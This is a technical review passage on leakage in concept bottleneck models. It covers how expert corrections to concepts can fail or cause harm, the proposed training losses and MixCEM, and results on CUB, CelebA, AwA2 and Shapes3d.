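*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that leakage results from how CBMs are defined. Training requires each representation to predict its concept, but the loss does not penalise any other information the representation contains. In the worst case, the representation of "red wings" could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the concept loss.

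According to the paper, an expert's correction has no well-defined value in an ordinary CBM. Carrying out the correction requires a value that represents "red wings". For the two species, that value is 0.95 or 0.65 depending on the bird, so the concept alone doesn't determine it. Entering 1 or a percentile is a convention for choosing a value.

The proposed repair, the minimal CBM, adds a penalty that pushes *I*(*Z*<sub>j</sub>; *X* | *C*<sub>j</sub>) towards zero, so that the representation *Z*<sub>j</sub> of concept *j* contains no information about the image *X* beyond the true concept *C*<sub>j</sub>. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty reduces to the squared distance between the encoder's value and a fixed target, +3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". On the logit scale, species A's 0.95 is 2.94 and species B's 0.65 is 0.62, so the squared distances from +3 are 0.003 and 5.7. Training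 therefore pulls B's value up towards A's, and random noise added to the encoder's output makes any remaining difference harder to detect. When an expert confirms red wings, the intervention sets the value to +3, which is close to what the encoder already outputs for red wings.

The paper measured the leak by training two classifiers to predict an unlabelled property, one from the true concepts alone and the other from the true concepts and the representations together. The leak is the drop in uncertainty from the first classifier to the second. On Shapes3d, where the task was to name an object's shape, a plain CBM's representations removed 18% of the uncertainty about floor and wall colour, which had no concept labels but were relevant to the task as the paper set it up. They also removed 21% of the uncertainty about the viewing angle, which was irrelevant to the task. With the strongest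 penalty, both figures fell to zero.

Leakage was harder to reduce on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the same measure fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%, and on CUB from 3.8% to 2.4%. Even so, minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty gained the most from corrections on these datasets, especially when the expert corrected only some of the concepts. On AwA2, where all the models leaked little, the methods performed almost identically.

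### What it costs to remove leakage

The table compares the accuracy of leaky models with that of models designed to leak less, before any correction. The leaky models are jointly trained CBMs with soft concepts or, in the paper on minimal CBMs, a plain CBM. The papers used different encoders and training schedules, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

| Method | Data | Leaky model | With the method | Source |
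|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training, soft concepts | CUB | 82.7% | 72.8% | Havasi and colleagues |
| Independent training, hard concepts | CUB | 82.7% | 79.5% | Havasi and colleagues |
| Independent training, hard concepts | Hospital records | 48.0% | 46.6% | Havasi and colleagues |
| Autoregressive, hard concepts | CUB | 82.7% | 81.7% | Havasi and colleagues |
| Autoregressive, hard concepts | Hospital records | 48.0% | 48.5% | Havasi and colleagues |
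| Minimal CBM, strongest penalty | CUB, 12 of 27 concept groups | 77.6% | 73.5% | *There Was Never a Bottleneck* |
| Minimal CBM, strongest penalty | Shapes3d, incomplete concepts | 100% | 30.1% | *There Was Never a Bottleneck* |
| Penalty on all image information | CUB | 70.8% | 72.6% | *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* |
| Penalty on all image information | AwA2 | 87.6% | 87.4% | *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* |

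An independently trained label predictor never encounters 0.95 or 0.65 during training, so it can't learn to split the birds at 0.8. On CUB, the mismatch between the true values it learned from and the probabilities it receives at test time probably explains much of the ten-point loss.

Hard concepts avoid that mismatch. Rounding turns both 0.95 and 0.65 into 1, so the expert's confirmation changes nothing. Accuracy on the two species is then 50% even before the expert intervenes, because "red wings" alone can't distinguish them. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports the same effect on two datasets with deliberately uninformative concepts, where accuracy was high with soft concepts but only about 50% with hard ones.

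Rounding alone isn't enough. If the encoder gave species B a value of 0.45, rounding would produce a 0, and a label predictor trained on the rounded predictions would learn that 0 means B. A true correction would again change the prediction from B to A. Hard CBMs therefore usually combine 0/1 values with independent training. Parisini and colleagues measured leakage close to zero in such models on every dataset they tried.

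A long list of hard concepts can still describe an image in more detail than intended. Mahinpei and colleagues divided digit images at random into "yes" and "no" groups 100 times and used each division as a concept. Hard values predicted whether a digit was even with 78.3% accuracy, and soft values with 92.4%. Only the 14.1-point difference is leakage as defined here, because the 78.3% comes from the true concept values.

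Havasi and colleagues attribute part of the cost of hard concepts to encoders that predict each concept separately. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales and the encoder can't tell which. It gives each a probability of 0.5, which implies a 25% chance of both and a 25% chance of neither. An autoregressive model predicts the concepts in sequence and takes the earlier ones into account:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{k} p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}).$$

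The model chooses concept values in sequence, so once it has chosen "fur", it can give "scales" a probability near zero. For each image, it draws 200 complete lists of concept values and averages the resulting answers. When an expert corrects a concept, the model puts her value in every list and gives more weight to lists whose earlier concepts make that value more probable. A correction can therefore also change the estimates of earlier concepts.

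This recovered most of the accuracy lost on CUB and all of it on the hospital records, but training took much longer. On CUB, it took roughly four and a half hours, compared with less than one hour for a soft model. The CUB accuracies aren't entirely comparable, because the hard models used a two-layer label predictor and the soft models used a linear one.

The loss of accuracy also stays small only if the concept set is complete, as it was in these two tests. On Shapes3d with incomplete concepts, the autoregressive model scored 29.7%, about the same as the minimal CBM with the strongest penalty. *There Was Never a Bottleneck* argues that such a drop shouldn't count against a model, since it means that the predictions rely less on unlabelled information. That explanation is fair, but a user who needs the shapes would still have a model that is wrong about 70% of the time. Havasi and colleagues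 restore the missing information through a bypass, and Espinosa Zarlenga argues for keeping some of the leakage. With the weakest penalty, the minimal CBM retained 100% accuracy although its representations removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about floor and wall colour, so leakage that is small by this measure can evidently still determine most of the predictions.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* describes a penalty on the information that concept values contain about the image in general, *I*(*X*; *C*), while training still rewards them for predicting the concepts and the task label. Accuracy rose for every type of CBM tested on CUB. On AwA2 the changes were small and mixed, and on aPY, a third set of photographs with labelled attributes, a jointly trained CBM improved from 79.7% to 86.0%. With the penalty, accuracy also rose steadily as the oracle corrected more concept groups,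 whereas the ordinary soft model's accuracy dipped partway through.

The evidence that this penalty works by reducing leakage is weaker. On CUB, the oracle impurity score of a jointly trained CBM fell from 4.7 to 2.0 with the penalty. But *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) decomposed that score for five image models and found that between 54% and 60% of its square came from how well each representation predicted its own concept, which isn't leakage. The paper that introduced the penalty also reports that plain CBMs sometimes retained less information about the image than the penalised ones. The accuracy gains may therefore come from something other than compression.

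## Can leakage be made harmless?

Removing leakage reduces accuracy only slightly when the concepts cover the task, but it can reduce accuracy a great deal when they don't. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. He argues that incomplete concept sets are the normal case, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a later task will need. An accurate model then has to take the missing information from the image, and he counts this as leakage whether it travels inside the concept representations or through a bypass.

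The argument assumes that people won't give up much accuracy for a more interpretable model. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies to support this, though a hospital that has to justify each decision might choose otherwise. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, which favours removing leakage, warns that a CEM may be even less interpretable than a plain CBM because its vectors can hold more extra information.

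### Two conditions for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that leakage can ruin corrections but says it doesn't have to. He calls leakage benign if it provides information missing from the concept set and doesn't interfere when an expert corrects a concept.

Suppose a knee's severity score is 1 point for bone spurs plus 2 points for joint narrowing. Each finding is present in half of all knees, independently of the other, and only spurs have labels. The definition splits each concept's representation into a part that a correction overwrites, *C̄*<sub>i</sub>, and a remainder that it leaves unchanged, *R*<sub>i</sub>. In a hybrid model, *C̄*<sub>i</sub> is the predicted value for spurs and *R*<sub>i</sub> is the bypass.

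Sufficiency means that the remainders, taken together as *R*, supply what the concepts lack:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

Once the true value for spurs is known, the only missing bit about the score is whether the joint is narrowed. A bypass unit that records the narrowing supplies that bit.

Localisation means that the information about a concept sits in the part that the expert can change:

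$$I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

where the subscript −*i* stands for all the other concepts. In the knee example, the value for spurs should add one bit about the score even to someone who already knows the contents of the bypass. If the bypass recorded spurs as well as narrowing, the value for spurs would add nothing, and the label predictor could ignore a correction without losing accuracy.

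The second equation doesn't capture the idea behind the condition for every task. In the earlier two-coin task, where the label is 1 only if both concepts are present, the left side is 0.5 bits and the right side is 0.31 bits even when the concept value and the bypass are both perfect. The sides differ because knowing one concept changes how much the other reveals about the label.

Both conditions describe the representations, and Espinosa Zarlenga points out that they can't guarantee useful corrections, because the effect of a correction also depends on the label predictor. A hybrid model can keep its concept values separate from its bypass and still hardly respond when an expert changes one of those values. In his account, benign leakage makes it possible for a model to be both accurate and responsive, but the model must still be trained to be both.

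### Training on corrected concepts

His proposed training term is the task loss with every labelled concept set to its true value:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\,y\big)\big].$$

Here *g*(*x* | *C* := *c*) is the label predictor's input after a full correction. Training adds this loss term, weighted by λ<sub>int</sub>, to the usual joint loss. Computing the term requires only one more run of the label predictor, and for a CEM it lengthened training by about 10%.

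The link to sufficiency takes three steps. After a full correction, the label predictor receives the true concepts *C* and the remainder *R*. With cross-entropy as the task loss, and a label predictor flexible enough to make the best use of its input, the lowest possible loss is the uncertainty that remains about the label, *H*(*Y* | *C*, *R*). That quantity can be rewritten as

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C).$$

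The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising the second, which is the quantity sufficiency requires. For the knees, *H*(*Y* | *C*) is one bit, and a bypass that records the narrowing reduces the loss to zero.

The proof doesn't cover localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation to arise because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. During training, the true value for spurs is always supplied in the same place, and using it there is simpler than storing a second copy in the bypass. To test this, he took an ordinary network with no training term for concept accuracy, picked 22 of its units, and overwrote them with true concept values when computing *L*<sub>int</sub>. The network began to respond to corrections, and the chosen units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. This supports the hypothesis, although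 0.81 is well below what models trained with such a term reach.

Some older methods train in a similar way. Independent training is the extreme case, because its label predictor receives only true concept values. CEM training, which corrects about a quarter of the concepts at random, is a milder case. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues named this procedure RandInt in *Concept Embedding Models*, and CEMs trained with it gained much more from corrections than those trained without it.

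RandInt works less well for a plain CBM than for a CEM. It helped slightly on CUB, where the concepts are complete, but hurt on CelebA, where six concepts cover little of the task. Overwriting a CBM's single number for a concept erases any extra information it held, whereas a CEM's vectors keep that information. The CBM's label predictor may therefore learn to rely less on that concept.

Espinosa Zarlenga regards random interventions (RandInt) as an implicit way to lower *L*<sub>int</sub>, but the two procedures prepare a model for different situations. With 22 concepts, RandInt corrects five or six at a time on average and almost never all of them, while *L*<sub>int</sub> covers only the case in which all 22 are correct.

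Espinosa Zarlenga, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, criticised RandInt on two other grounds. It penalises a wrong answer equally however many corrections the model has received, and it treats all concepts as equally likely to be corrected. Their intervention-aware CEM also learns which concept to ask about next. It does so by imitating a program that has access to the right answer and always picks the correction that makes this answer most probable. Each training step simulates a series of *T* corrections and uses the task loss

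$$\frac{L_{\text{start}} + \gamma^{T} L_{\text{end}}}{1 + \gamma^{T}},$$

where *L*<sub>start</sub> and *L*<sub>end</sub> are the losses before and after the series. With their setting of γ = 1.1, a mistake after six corrections counts about 1.8 times as much as a mistake at the start.

On CUB with a quarter of the concept groups, the new model was slightly less accurate than an ordinary CEM before any corrections (74.7% against 75.5%), but it gained more from them. On full CUB and CelebA, after many corrections, it did better with a random order than the ordinary CEM did with an order chosen by the program that had the right answers. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also detected more leakage in the new model than in CBMs or ordinary CEMs. The model with the most leakage therefore responded best to corrections, which is hard to reconcile with the view that leakage always weakens them.

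How well the heavier penalty after corrections works depends on the model's design. *Learning to Receive Help* reports that training with this penalty made CBMs with one number per concept more accurate after many corrections, especially if they passed on logits. These models still weren't competitive both with and without corrections, and the paper suggests that concept vectors may be crucial for achieving both.

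### The case for benign leakage on birds

Espinosa Zarlenga ran his main comparison on CUB with seven of the 28 concept groups (22 concepts). The leaky model was a hybrid with 500 unlabelled units, trained with *L*<sub>int</sub>. The model with minimal leakage was an independently trained CBM.

| Measure | Hybrid with *L*<sub>int</sub> | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before correction | 73.3% | 47.6% |
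| Concept AUC | 0.937 | 0.939 |
| Top five weights shared with an independent CBM | 4.31 | 4.45 |

The last row bears on the complaint that a leaky model no longer reasons with its concepts. Both label predictors are linear, so for each species he listed the five inputs with the largest weights. Any of the hybrid's 522 inputs could have made its list, but on average 4.31 of the five were also on the independent CBM's list. The average overlap was 4.45 between two independent CBMs that started from different random weights, and only 2.01 for a hybrid trained without *L*<sub>int</sub>.

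By these measures, the hybrid appears to use its main concepts much as the independent CBM does. But the comparison leaves out the combined effect of the smaller weights, and 500 small contributions can easily decide between two similar species. With several concepts corrected, the hybrid was more accurate than the independent CBM with all 22 corrected, which suggests that the bypass contributed a good deal. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage can't fully explain the label either if its concepts are incomplete.

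The accuracy gap also overstates how much this task depends on leakage, because the independent CBM's low score comes largely from its encoder's mistakes. AwA2 with nine concepts is a better example of missing information, because a large gap remains even with the true concept values.

Leaky models responded very differently to corrections on the 22-concept task. CEMs with random interventions, a related model with probabilistic vectors, and hybrids with a small bypass all improved as the program corrected more concepts. Jointly trained CBMs that pass on logits, hybrids with 500 extra units, and CEMs without random interventions barely improved or got worse.

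With all 112 concepts, the three designs that failed at 22 concepts improved with corrections, though less than the independent CBM, and the CEM without random interventions gained very little. Leakage alone therefore can't explain the earlier failures. The label predictor probably relies less on other information when the concept set is complete.

Adding *L*<sub>int</sub> made all three designs responsive on the 22-concept task. It also worked for leaky models on four other tasks, as long as corrections didn't erase the leaked information. On AwA2 with nine concepts, a jointly trained CBM with one number per concept started out more accurate than the independent CBM, then lost accuracy as corrections overwrote the leaked information.

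Marcou and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, tested the extra loss *L*<sub>int</sub> in their stochastic CBM, whose unlabelled units shift when an expert corrects a related concept. With 20 unlabelled units, corrections helped with or without *L*<sub>int</sub>. With 500 units and no *L*<sub>int</sub>, accuracy stayed almost flat however many concepts they corrected. Adding *L*<sub>int</sub> made the 500-unit model improve with corrections about as much as the 20-unit model. Concept accuracy was similar in all these cases, so the difference came from how the models used the corrected values.

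### A true correction that multiplies the error

Verghese and colleagues, again including Espinosa Zarlenga, asked whether sufficiency and localisation rule out intervention harm, which they write for a set of corrected concepts *S* as

$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_{\varnothing}.$$

*R*<sub>S</sub> is the expected task loss after the concepts in *S* are set to their true values and the bypass is left unchanged. *R*<sub>∅</sub> is the expected task loss before any correction. The harm is partial if *S* leaves some labelled concepts uncorrected.

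Their Theorem 1 shows that localisation can hold exactly, and sufficiency as closely as anyone likes, while the harm exceeds any chosen number. The proof constructs an example, which the knee score fits with one change. The bypass unit now records 1 if the narrowing and the *predicted* value for spurs differ and 0 if they match, instead of recording the narrowing directly.

Before a correction, the label predictor can use this code to get the narrowing right every time. If the model predicts spurs and the unit is 1, for example, the label predictor infers that there is no narrowing. This works even when the encoder is wrong about the spurs, because the unit is defined relative to the encoder's own prediction. A mistake about spurs then causes an error of only one point.

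A correction changes the value for spurs but not the unit. The label predictor then compares the unit with the true value for spurs, so it infers the opposite of the true value for narrowing. The table covers every kind of knee for which the encoder gets the spurs wrong.

| True findings | True score | Predicted spurs | Bypass unit | Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
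| Neither | 0 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Spurs only | 1 | No | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Narrowing only | 2 | Yes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | No | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In each row, the correction increases the score's error from one point to two, so the squared error rises from 1 to 4. When the encoder is right about the spurs, the correction changes nothing, so every correction that has an effect makes the prediction worse.

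For the general case, let the encoder be wrong about spurs in a share *p* of knees, and let narrowing be worth *b* points, with *b* above 1. The expected squared error is *p* before the correction and *b*²*p* after it, so

$$\eta = (b^2 - 1)\,p.$$

With *p* = 0.01 and *b* = 2, the error rises from 0.01 to 0.04, and the harm is 0.03.

The example satisfies localisation exactly, because the value for spurs adds one full bit of information about the score once the bypass unit is known. Sufficiency nearly holds, because the unit determines the narrowing, given the true value for spurs, except where the encoder was wrong. Those errors leave a gap of −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), or about 0.08 bits at *p* = 0.01.

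The harm has no upper limit because *b* has none. Mutual information measures how well the unit identifies the narrowing, but not how many points the narrowing is worth. Verghese and colleagues can therefore choose *p* small enough to bring the sufficiency gap below any limit, then choose *b* large enough to raise the harm above any limit. At *p* = 0.01, a harm of 1 requires narrowing to be worth about 10 points.

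If *b* stays fixed, the harm shrinks towards zero along with *p*. It is always less than 4*p* times the variance of the score, so it can be large relative to the spread of the scores only if the encoder is often wrong. Counting only right and wrong answers would show no harm in this example, because the model is wrong about the same knees before and after. The theorem's dramatic wording therefore depends on squared error and on a target with no fixed scale. The reversal is more worrying, because a doctor would fix a real mistake and move the score further from the truth.

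Espinosa Zarlenga's earlier paper had already stated that the two conditions alone don't secure intervenability. The theorem proves this using a label predictor that is optimal for uncorrected inputs, apart from rounding to valid scores. In the example, training with *L*<sub>int</sub> would favour a bypass unit that simply recorded the narrowing. That unit would give the same error before a correction and none after it, so the example isn't a case against *L*<sub>int</sub>.

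### Halfway through the corrections

*L*<sub>int</sub> has a different weakness. It depends only on the fully corrected state, and experts usually stop well before reaching it. Suppose the target is the sum of two concepts, *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>, and the label predictor adds them correctly. For one input, the true values are (1, 0), but the encoder predicts (0, 1).

| State | Concept values | Predicted sum | Squared error |
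|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| After correcting *c*<sub>1</sub> | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| After correcting both | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The encoder's two mistakes cancel out, and the first correction removes only one of them. Correcting *c*<sub>2</sub> first makes the values (0, 0), and the sum is again off by one. *L*<sub>int</sub> is already zero for this input, so minimizing it requires no change. The example involves no leakage or bypass.

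Intervention harm, as used here, concerns the average over inputs, so one such input isn't enough to show it. Suppose the encoder's mistakes about *c*<sub>1</sub> occur either alone or with an opposite mistake about *c*<sub>2</sub>. Correcting only *c*<sub>1</sub> then raises the expected squared error if more than half of the mistakes about *c*<sub>1</sub> occur with an opposite mistake about *c*<sub>2</sub>. That could happen if the encoder often reports one of two similar findings in place of the other.

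A bypass creates more opportunities for this problem. Verghese and colleagues suggest that the label predictor learns which concept values and bypass values usually occur together, including the encoder's typical mistakes. A partial correction may then produce a combination that never appeared in training. The less the labelled concepts cover, the more the predictor depends on the combinations it learned.

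### Penalising each harmful step

Their remedy is a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}_{(S,i)}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\big[\ell_{S\cup\{i\}} - \ell_S\big]_+.$$

Here ℓ<sub>S</sub> is the task loss for one input after the concepts in *S* are corrected, and *i* is the next concept to correct. The brackets with the plus sign replace negative values with zero, so only increases in the loss are penalized. For the input in the last table, correcting *c*<sub>1</sub> raises the loss by 1, so the penalty for that step is 1.

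There are too many possible steps to check them all, so each training batch uses five random ones. For each step, the program picks how many concepts are already correct, then which ones, then the next concept. This loss updates only the label predictor and the bypass. If it could also change the concept predictions, the model could lower the loss by predicting the concepts differently. When Verghese and colleagues allowed this, concept errors increased.

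This can't repair every case. In the sum example, the values (1, 1) can come from a half-corrected mistake, where the answer should be 1, or from an input that has both concepts, where it should be 2. A label predictor that receives only those two numbers can't tell which, though a model with a bypass might.

Verghese and colleagues first tested the losses on synthetic data with five labelled concepts, few enough to check all 120 orders of correction. Without either loss, 84% of the orders passed through at least one harmful state. *L*<sub>int</sub> made full corrections helpful on average, but partial corrections could still cause harm. Adding *L*<sub>mono</sub> reduced the largest harm from partial corrections by up to 99.7%. On its own, *L*<sub>mono</sub> was less effective than *L*<sub>int</sub> at preventing harm from full corrections, so the two losses work best together.

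For the test on CUB, they used all 312 attributes, labeled separately for each photograph, which avoids the majority vote discussed earlier. They drew 80 sets of 50 concepts each, which left different amounts of information about the species unexplained. For each set, they trained three hybrid models with 32 bypass units: one with neither loss, one with only *L*<sub>int</sub>, and one with both. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders.

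Without *L*<sub>int</sub> or *L*<sub>mono</sub>, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average task loss by 0.0198. With *L*<sub>int</sub>, full correction lowered it by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction orders still passed through a harmful state. Adding *L*<sub>mono</sub> cut that share to 51.4%. Accuracy before any correction stayed at about 78% in all three cases. Across the models, harm was greater for concept sets that left more of the species information unexplained.

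The harm behind the 91.2% share was small. Verghese and colleagues counted an order as harmful if the average loss rose by more than 0.00000001 at any point. The largest partial harm they found averaged 0.0054 with *L*<sub>int</sub> and 0.0004 with both losses. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right species, so a rise of 0.0054 lowers that probability by about half a percent of its value, for example from 60% to 59.7%. With both losses, it would stay at almost exactly 60%.

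*L*<sub>int</sub> also made the concept predictions slightly worse, which accuracy alone doesn't show. Their mean squared error rose from 0.141 to 0.156, and adding *L*<sub>mono</sub> brought it down only to 0.146. An expert would therefore have slightly more to correct.

The figures for harm are averages over 2,374 test images, so serious harm from a correction for some birds may be offset by improvements for others. The 512 orders also cover at most about 25,000 of the roughly 10<sup>15</sup> possible combinations of corrected concepts, so other combinations may do more harm than any tested.

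Experts also don't correct concepts in random order. They start with whatever looks wrong or whatever a selection rule suggests, and stop after a few. This order could be safer or more harmful than a random one, and training with *L*<sub>mono</sub> uses random orders too. Random orders produce some implausible states. For example, correcting "black wing" but not a false "brown wing" leaves a description of a bird that may not exist. Correcting whole groups of concepts, as most CUB experiments do, would avoid some of these states.

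Verghese and colleagues leave other orders of correction to future work. They also didn't test CEMs trained with random interventions or the intervention-aware CEM. Both are trained on partly corrected concepts and might have less partial harm to begin with.

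## What happens when the input is unlike the training data?

Most of the results so far come from test images that resemble the training images. A clinic will eventually get X-rays that differ systematically from the training data, such as grainier ones or ones from a different machine. An expert should be most useful on these out-of-distribution inputs, because the encoder may misread half the findings on a grainy X-ray that a radiologist can still read easily.

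Correcting concepts in a plain CBM can still work when the input is unlike the training data. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added salt-and-pepper noise to CUB's test photographs, setting up to 10% of the colour values in each to the maximum or minimum. Accuracy fell from 71.0% to 14.4%. After a program corrected every concept, accuracy was 98.0% on both the noisy and the clean photographs. These figures must match because a fully corrected plain CBM gives the label predictor only the true concept values, which noise doesn't change.

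Restoring accuracy takes more corrections on noisy images than on clean ones because the encoder makes more mistakes. With 20% of the concept groups corrected, the plain CBM reached 38.3% accuracy on noisy photographs and 80.4% on clean ones.

### How a bypass spoils the correction

Models with a bypass can fail even after the expert has corrected every concept. Suppose the toy knee model, whose score is 2 × spurs + narrowing − 1.5, also has a bypass that adds a number computed from the image. On ordinary X-rays, this number stays between −1 and 1. On a clean X-ray of a patient with both findings, it is 0.5. On a grainy copy, the encoder outputs 0.5 for each finding and the bypass adds −4.

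| Model and X-ray | Probability of severe disease before correction | After correcting both findings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, clean | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Plain, grainy | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| With bypass, clean | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| With bypass, grainy | 0.02 | 0.08 |

On the grainy X-ray, the radiologist's corrections raise the score by 1.5 in both models. This restores the answer the plain model gave on the clean X-ray. The other model's score still includes the −4, which no correction can remove.

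Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. The bypass carries information from the corrupted image, and the correction does not remove that information. The label predictor then combines true concept values with bypass values it never received in training. The same thing happens inside a CEM. When an expert confirms a spur, the model swaps in the "present" vector, but the encoder computes that vector from the same grainy image.

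The table shows task accuracy in percent, first on clean images and then on noisy ones. A fully corrected model receives the same concept values for both copies of an image, so any remaining gap must come from the bypass.

| Model | CUB, no corrections | CUB, all corrected | CelebA, no corrections | CelebA, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 71.0 / 14.4 | 98.0 / 98.0 | 24.2 / 10.7 | 40.2 / 40.2 |
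| Hybrid model | 73.7 / 9.0 | 98.1 / 93.3 | 35.4 / 10.7 | 36.4 / 10.9 |
| Post-hoc CBM with residual | 71.8 / 4.3 | 88.1 / 50.3 | 15.4 / 3.4 | 27.9 / 14.0 |
| CEM | 76.7 / 9.7 | 98.8 / 96.1 | 34.9 / 6.5 | 54.8 / 11.8 |
| Intervention-aware CEM | 73.3 / 11.0 | 99.9 / 99.7 | 36.9 / 9.5 | 68.8 / 33.2 |

On CUB, where the concepts are complete, the poisoning is mild except in the residual model. On CelebA, where six concepts cover only part of the task, it removes most of the benefit of correcting concepts. The clearest comparison is on CUB with 22 concepts. With all of them corrected, the hybrid model beat the plain CBM on clean photographs (87.5% to 79.6%) but lost to it on noisy ones (24.3% to 79.6%). A label predictor with few concepts probably relies more on the bypass, so corrupting the bypass does more damage.

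Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also plotted the CEM's concept vectors in two dimensions. Clean and noisy photographs formed separate clusters, which stayed apart after every concept had been corrected. Such plots can exaggerate how separate two groups are, so the accuracy gaps are better evidence.

### A floor for accuracy after correction

Someone who knows only that a knee has spurs can already make a better guess about its severity than someone who knows nothing. A model that has been told about the spurs, and has the X-ray as well, should do at least as well as that person. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues turn this into a requirement called bounded intervenability. For any set *S* of corrected concepts,

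$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[\,p_S(y)\,\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\,P(y \mid c_S)\,\big].$$

Here *p*<sub>S</sub>(*y*) is the probability the model assigns to the correct label after the correction, and *P*(*y* | *c*<sub>S</sub>) is the probability the best possible predictor would assign to it using only the corrected concepts. In the two-coin task, where the label is 1 only if *c* and an unlabelled concept *u* are both present, a predictor can reach 75% accuracy using *c* alone. A model should therefore reach 75% once an expert has corrected *c*, however noisy the image is.

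The definition is too strict because it covers every possible test distribution. If spurs indicated mild disease in one hospital and severe disease in another, no model could guarantee the floor in both. The requirement makes sense for changes, such as noise, that affect how the image looks but not how the concepts relate to the label.

Bounded intervenability is in tension with compensating for missing concepts. To compensate, the label predictor has to receive information from the image even after a correction. But to keep performance above the floor on a corrupted image, a correction has to make the predictor's input resemble its training inputs again, which is easiest if no information from the image reaches it.

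Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues estimated the floor by training a small network on the true concepts, with a random quarter of them blanked out each time. This estimate can be too low. It was 54.8% for all six CelebA concepts, but a probabilistic CBM reached 63.0% from the same six values. Correcting a concept in that model inserts a learned constant vector, so a fully corrected bottleneck contains nothing from the image.

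### Closing the bypass when the encoder is unsure

To fix this problem, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model (MixCEM), a CEM that uses less of its bypass when its concept predictions are uncertain. They had noticed that the CEM's concept predictions were much less certain on noisy photographs than on clean ones.

For each concept, MixCEM learns a global vector for "present" and another for "absent", which are the same for every image. It also computes a residual vector for each from the image, and adds the two together:

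$$c^{\pm} = \bar{c}^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p})\big)\,r^{\pm}(x).$$

The bar marks the global vector, *r*(*x*) is the residual, and *H*(p̂) is the entropy, in bits, of the encoder's probability for the concept. If the encoder gives bone spurs a probability of 0.99, the residual keeps 92% of its size. At 0.9 it keeps 53%, and at 0.5 it disappears. As in an ordinary CEM, the model then mixes the "present" and "absent" vectors, and an expert's correction selects one of them. If the encoder's probability is 0.5, the correction inserts a constant, as it would in a plain CBM.

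On the grainy X-ray in the toy example, both findings had a probability of 0.5, so this rule would shrink the −4 to zero and the radiologist's corrections would work. But if noise had led the encoder to give each finding a probability of 0.95, 71% of the −4 would remain and the corrected probability would be only about 0.20. MixCEM therefore needs probabilities that reflect its real uncertainty. After training, it rescales each concept's logit so that the probabilities fit a set of validation images. Those images are clean, so good calibration on them doesn't guarantee good calibration on noisy ones.

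Two further measures teach the label predictor to manage without the residuals. Training sets residuals to zero at random, and at test time the model averages its predictions over 50 random choices of which residuals to drop. Training also adds a loss on the true concepts:

$$L = L_Y\big(f(g(x)),y\big) + \lambda_c L_C + \lambda_p L_Y\big(f(\bar{c}),y\big).$$

In the last term, the label predictor receives only global vectors, chosen according to the true concept labels. This term resembles the loss *L*<sub>int</sub> from the previous section, which also scores the model after a full correction, but *L*<sub>int</sub> leaves the bypass open.

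Much of the model's response to corrections seems to come from the loss on true concepts. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave this loss little weight, corrections helped less on both clean and noisy photographs. When they kept it but removed the concept loss, the model still responded well to corrections. Random dropping made little difference on the 22-concept version of CUB but clearly helped with noisy images on CelebA. Calibration helped on the incomplete versions of CUB and AwA2 but hurt on CelebA. The researchers ran most of these comparisons on a quarter of the training data for a single task.

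### What the repair gains

The next table shows accuracy on noisy images only, in percent, as the program corrected a growing share of the concepts in random order.

| Dataset and model | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, plain CBM | 14.4 | 38.3 | 77.6 | 91.9 | 96.6 | 98.0 |
| CUB, CEM | 9.7 | 32.6 | 68.3 | 85.1 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| CUB, MixCEM | 17.3 | 62.2 | 90.8 | 96.8 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
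| CelebA, CEM | 6.5 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 11.8 |
| CelebA, probabilistic CBM | 12.9 | 19.5 | 23.8 | 31.1 | 42.3 | 63.0 |
| CelebA, MixCEM | 11.8 | 18.1 | 22.9 | 31.0 | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| CelebA, estimated floor | 0.4 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 54.8 |

MixCEM led the CEM by about 51 percentage points on CelebA when every concept was corrected. On AwA2 with nine concepts, it beat the CEM by up to about 48 points and the intervention-aware CEM by up to about 41. It reached about 84% on noisy images when all nine concepts were corrected. In tests by Marcou and colleagues, a linear classifier given the true values of the same nine concepts reached about 76%, so MixCEM's residuals apparently supplied useful information despite the noise.

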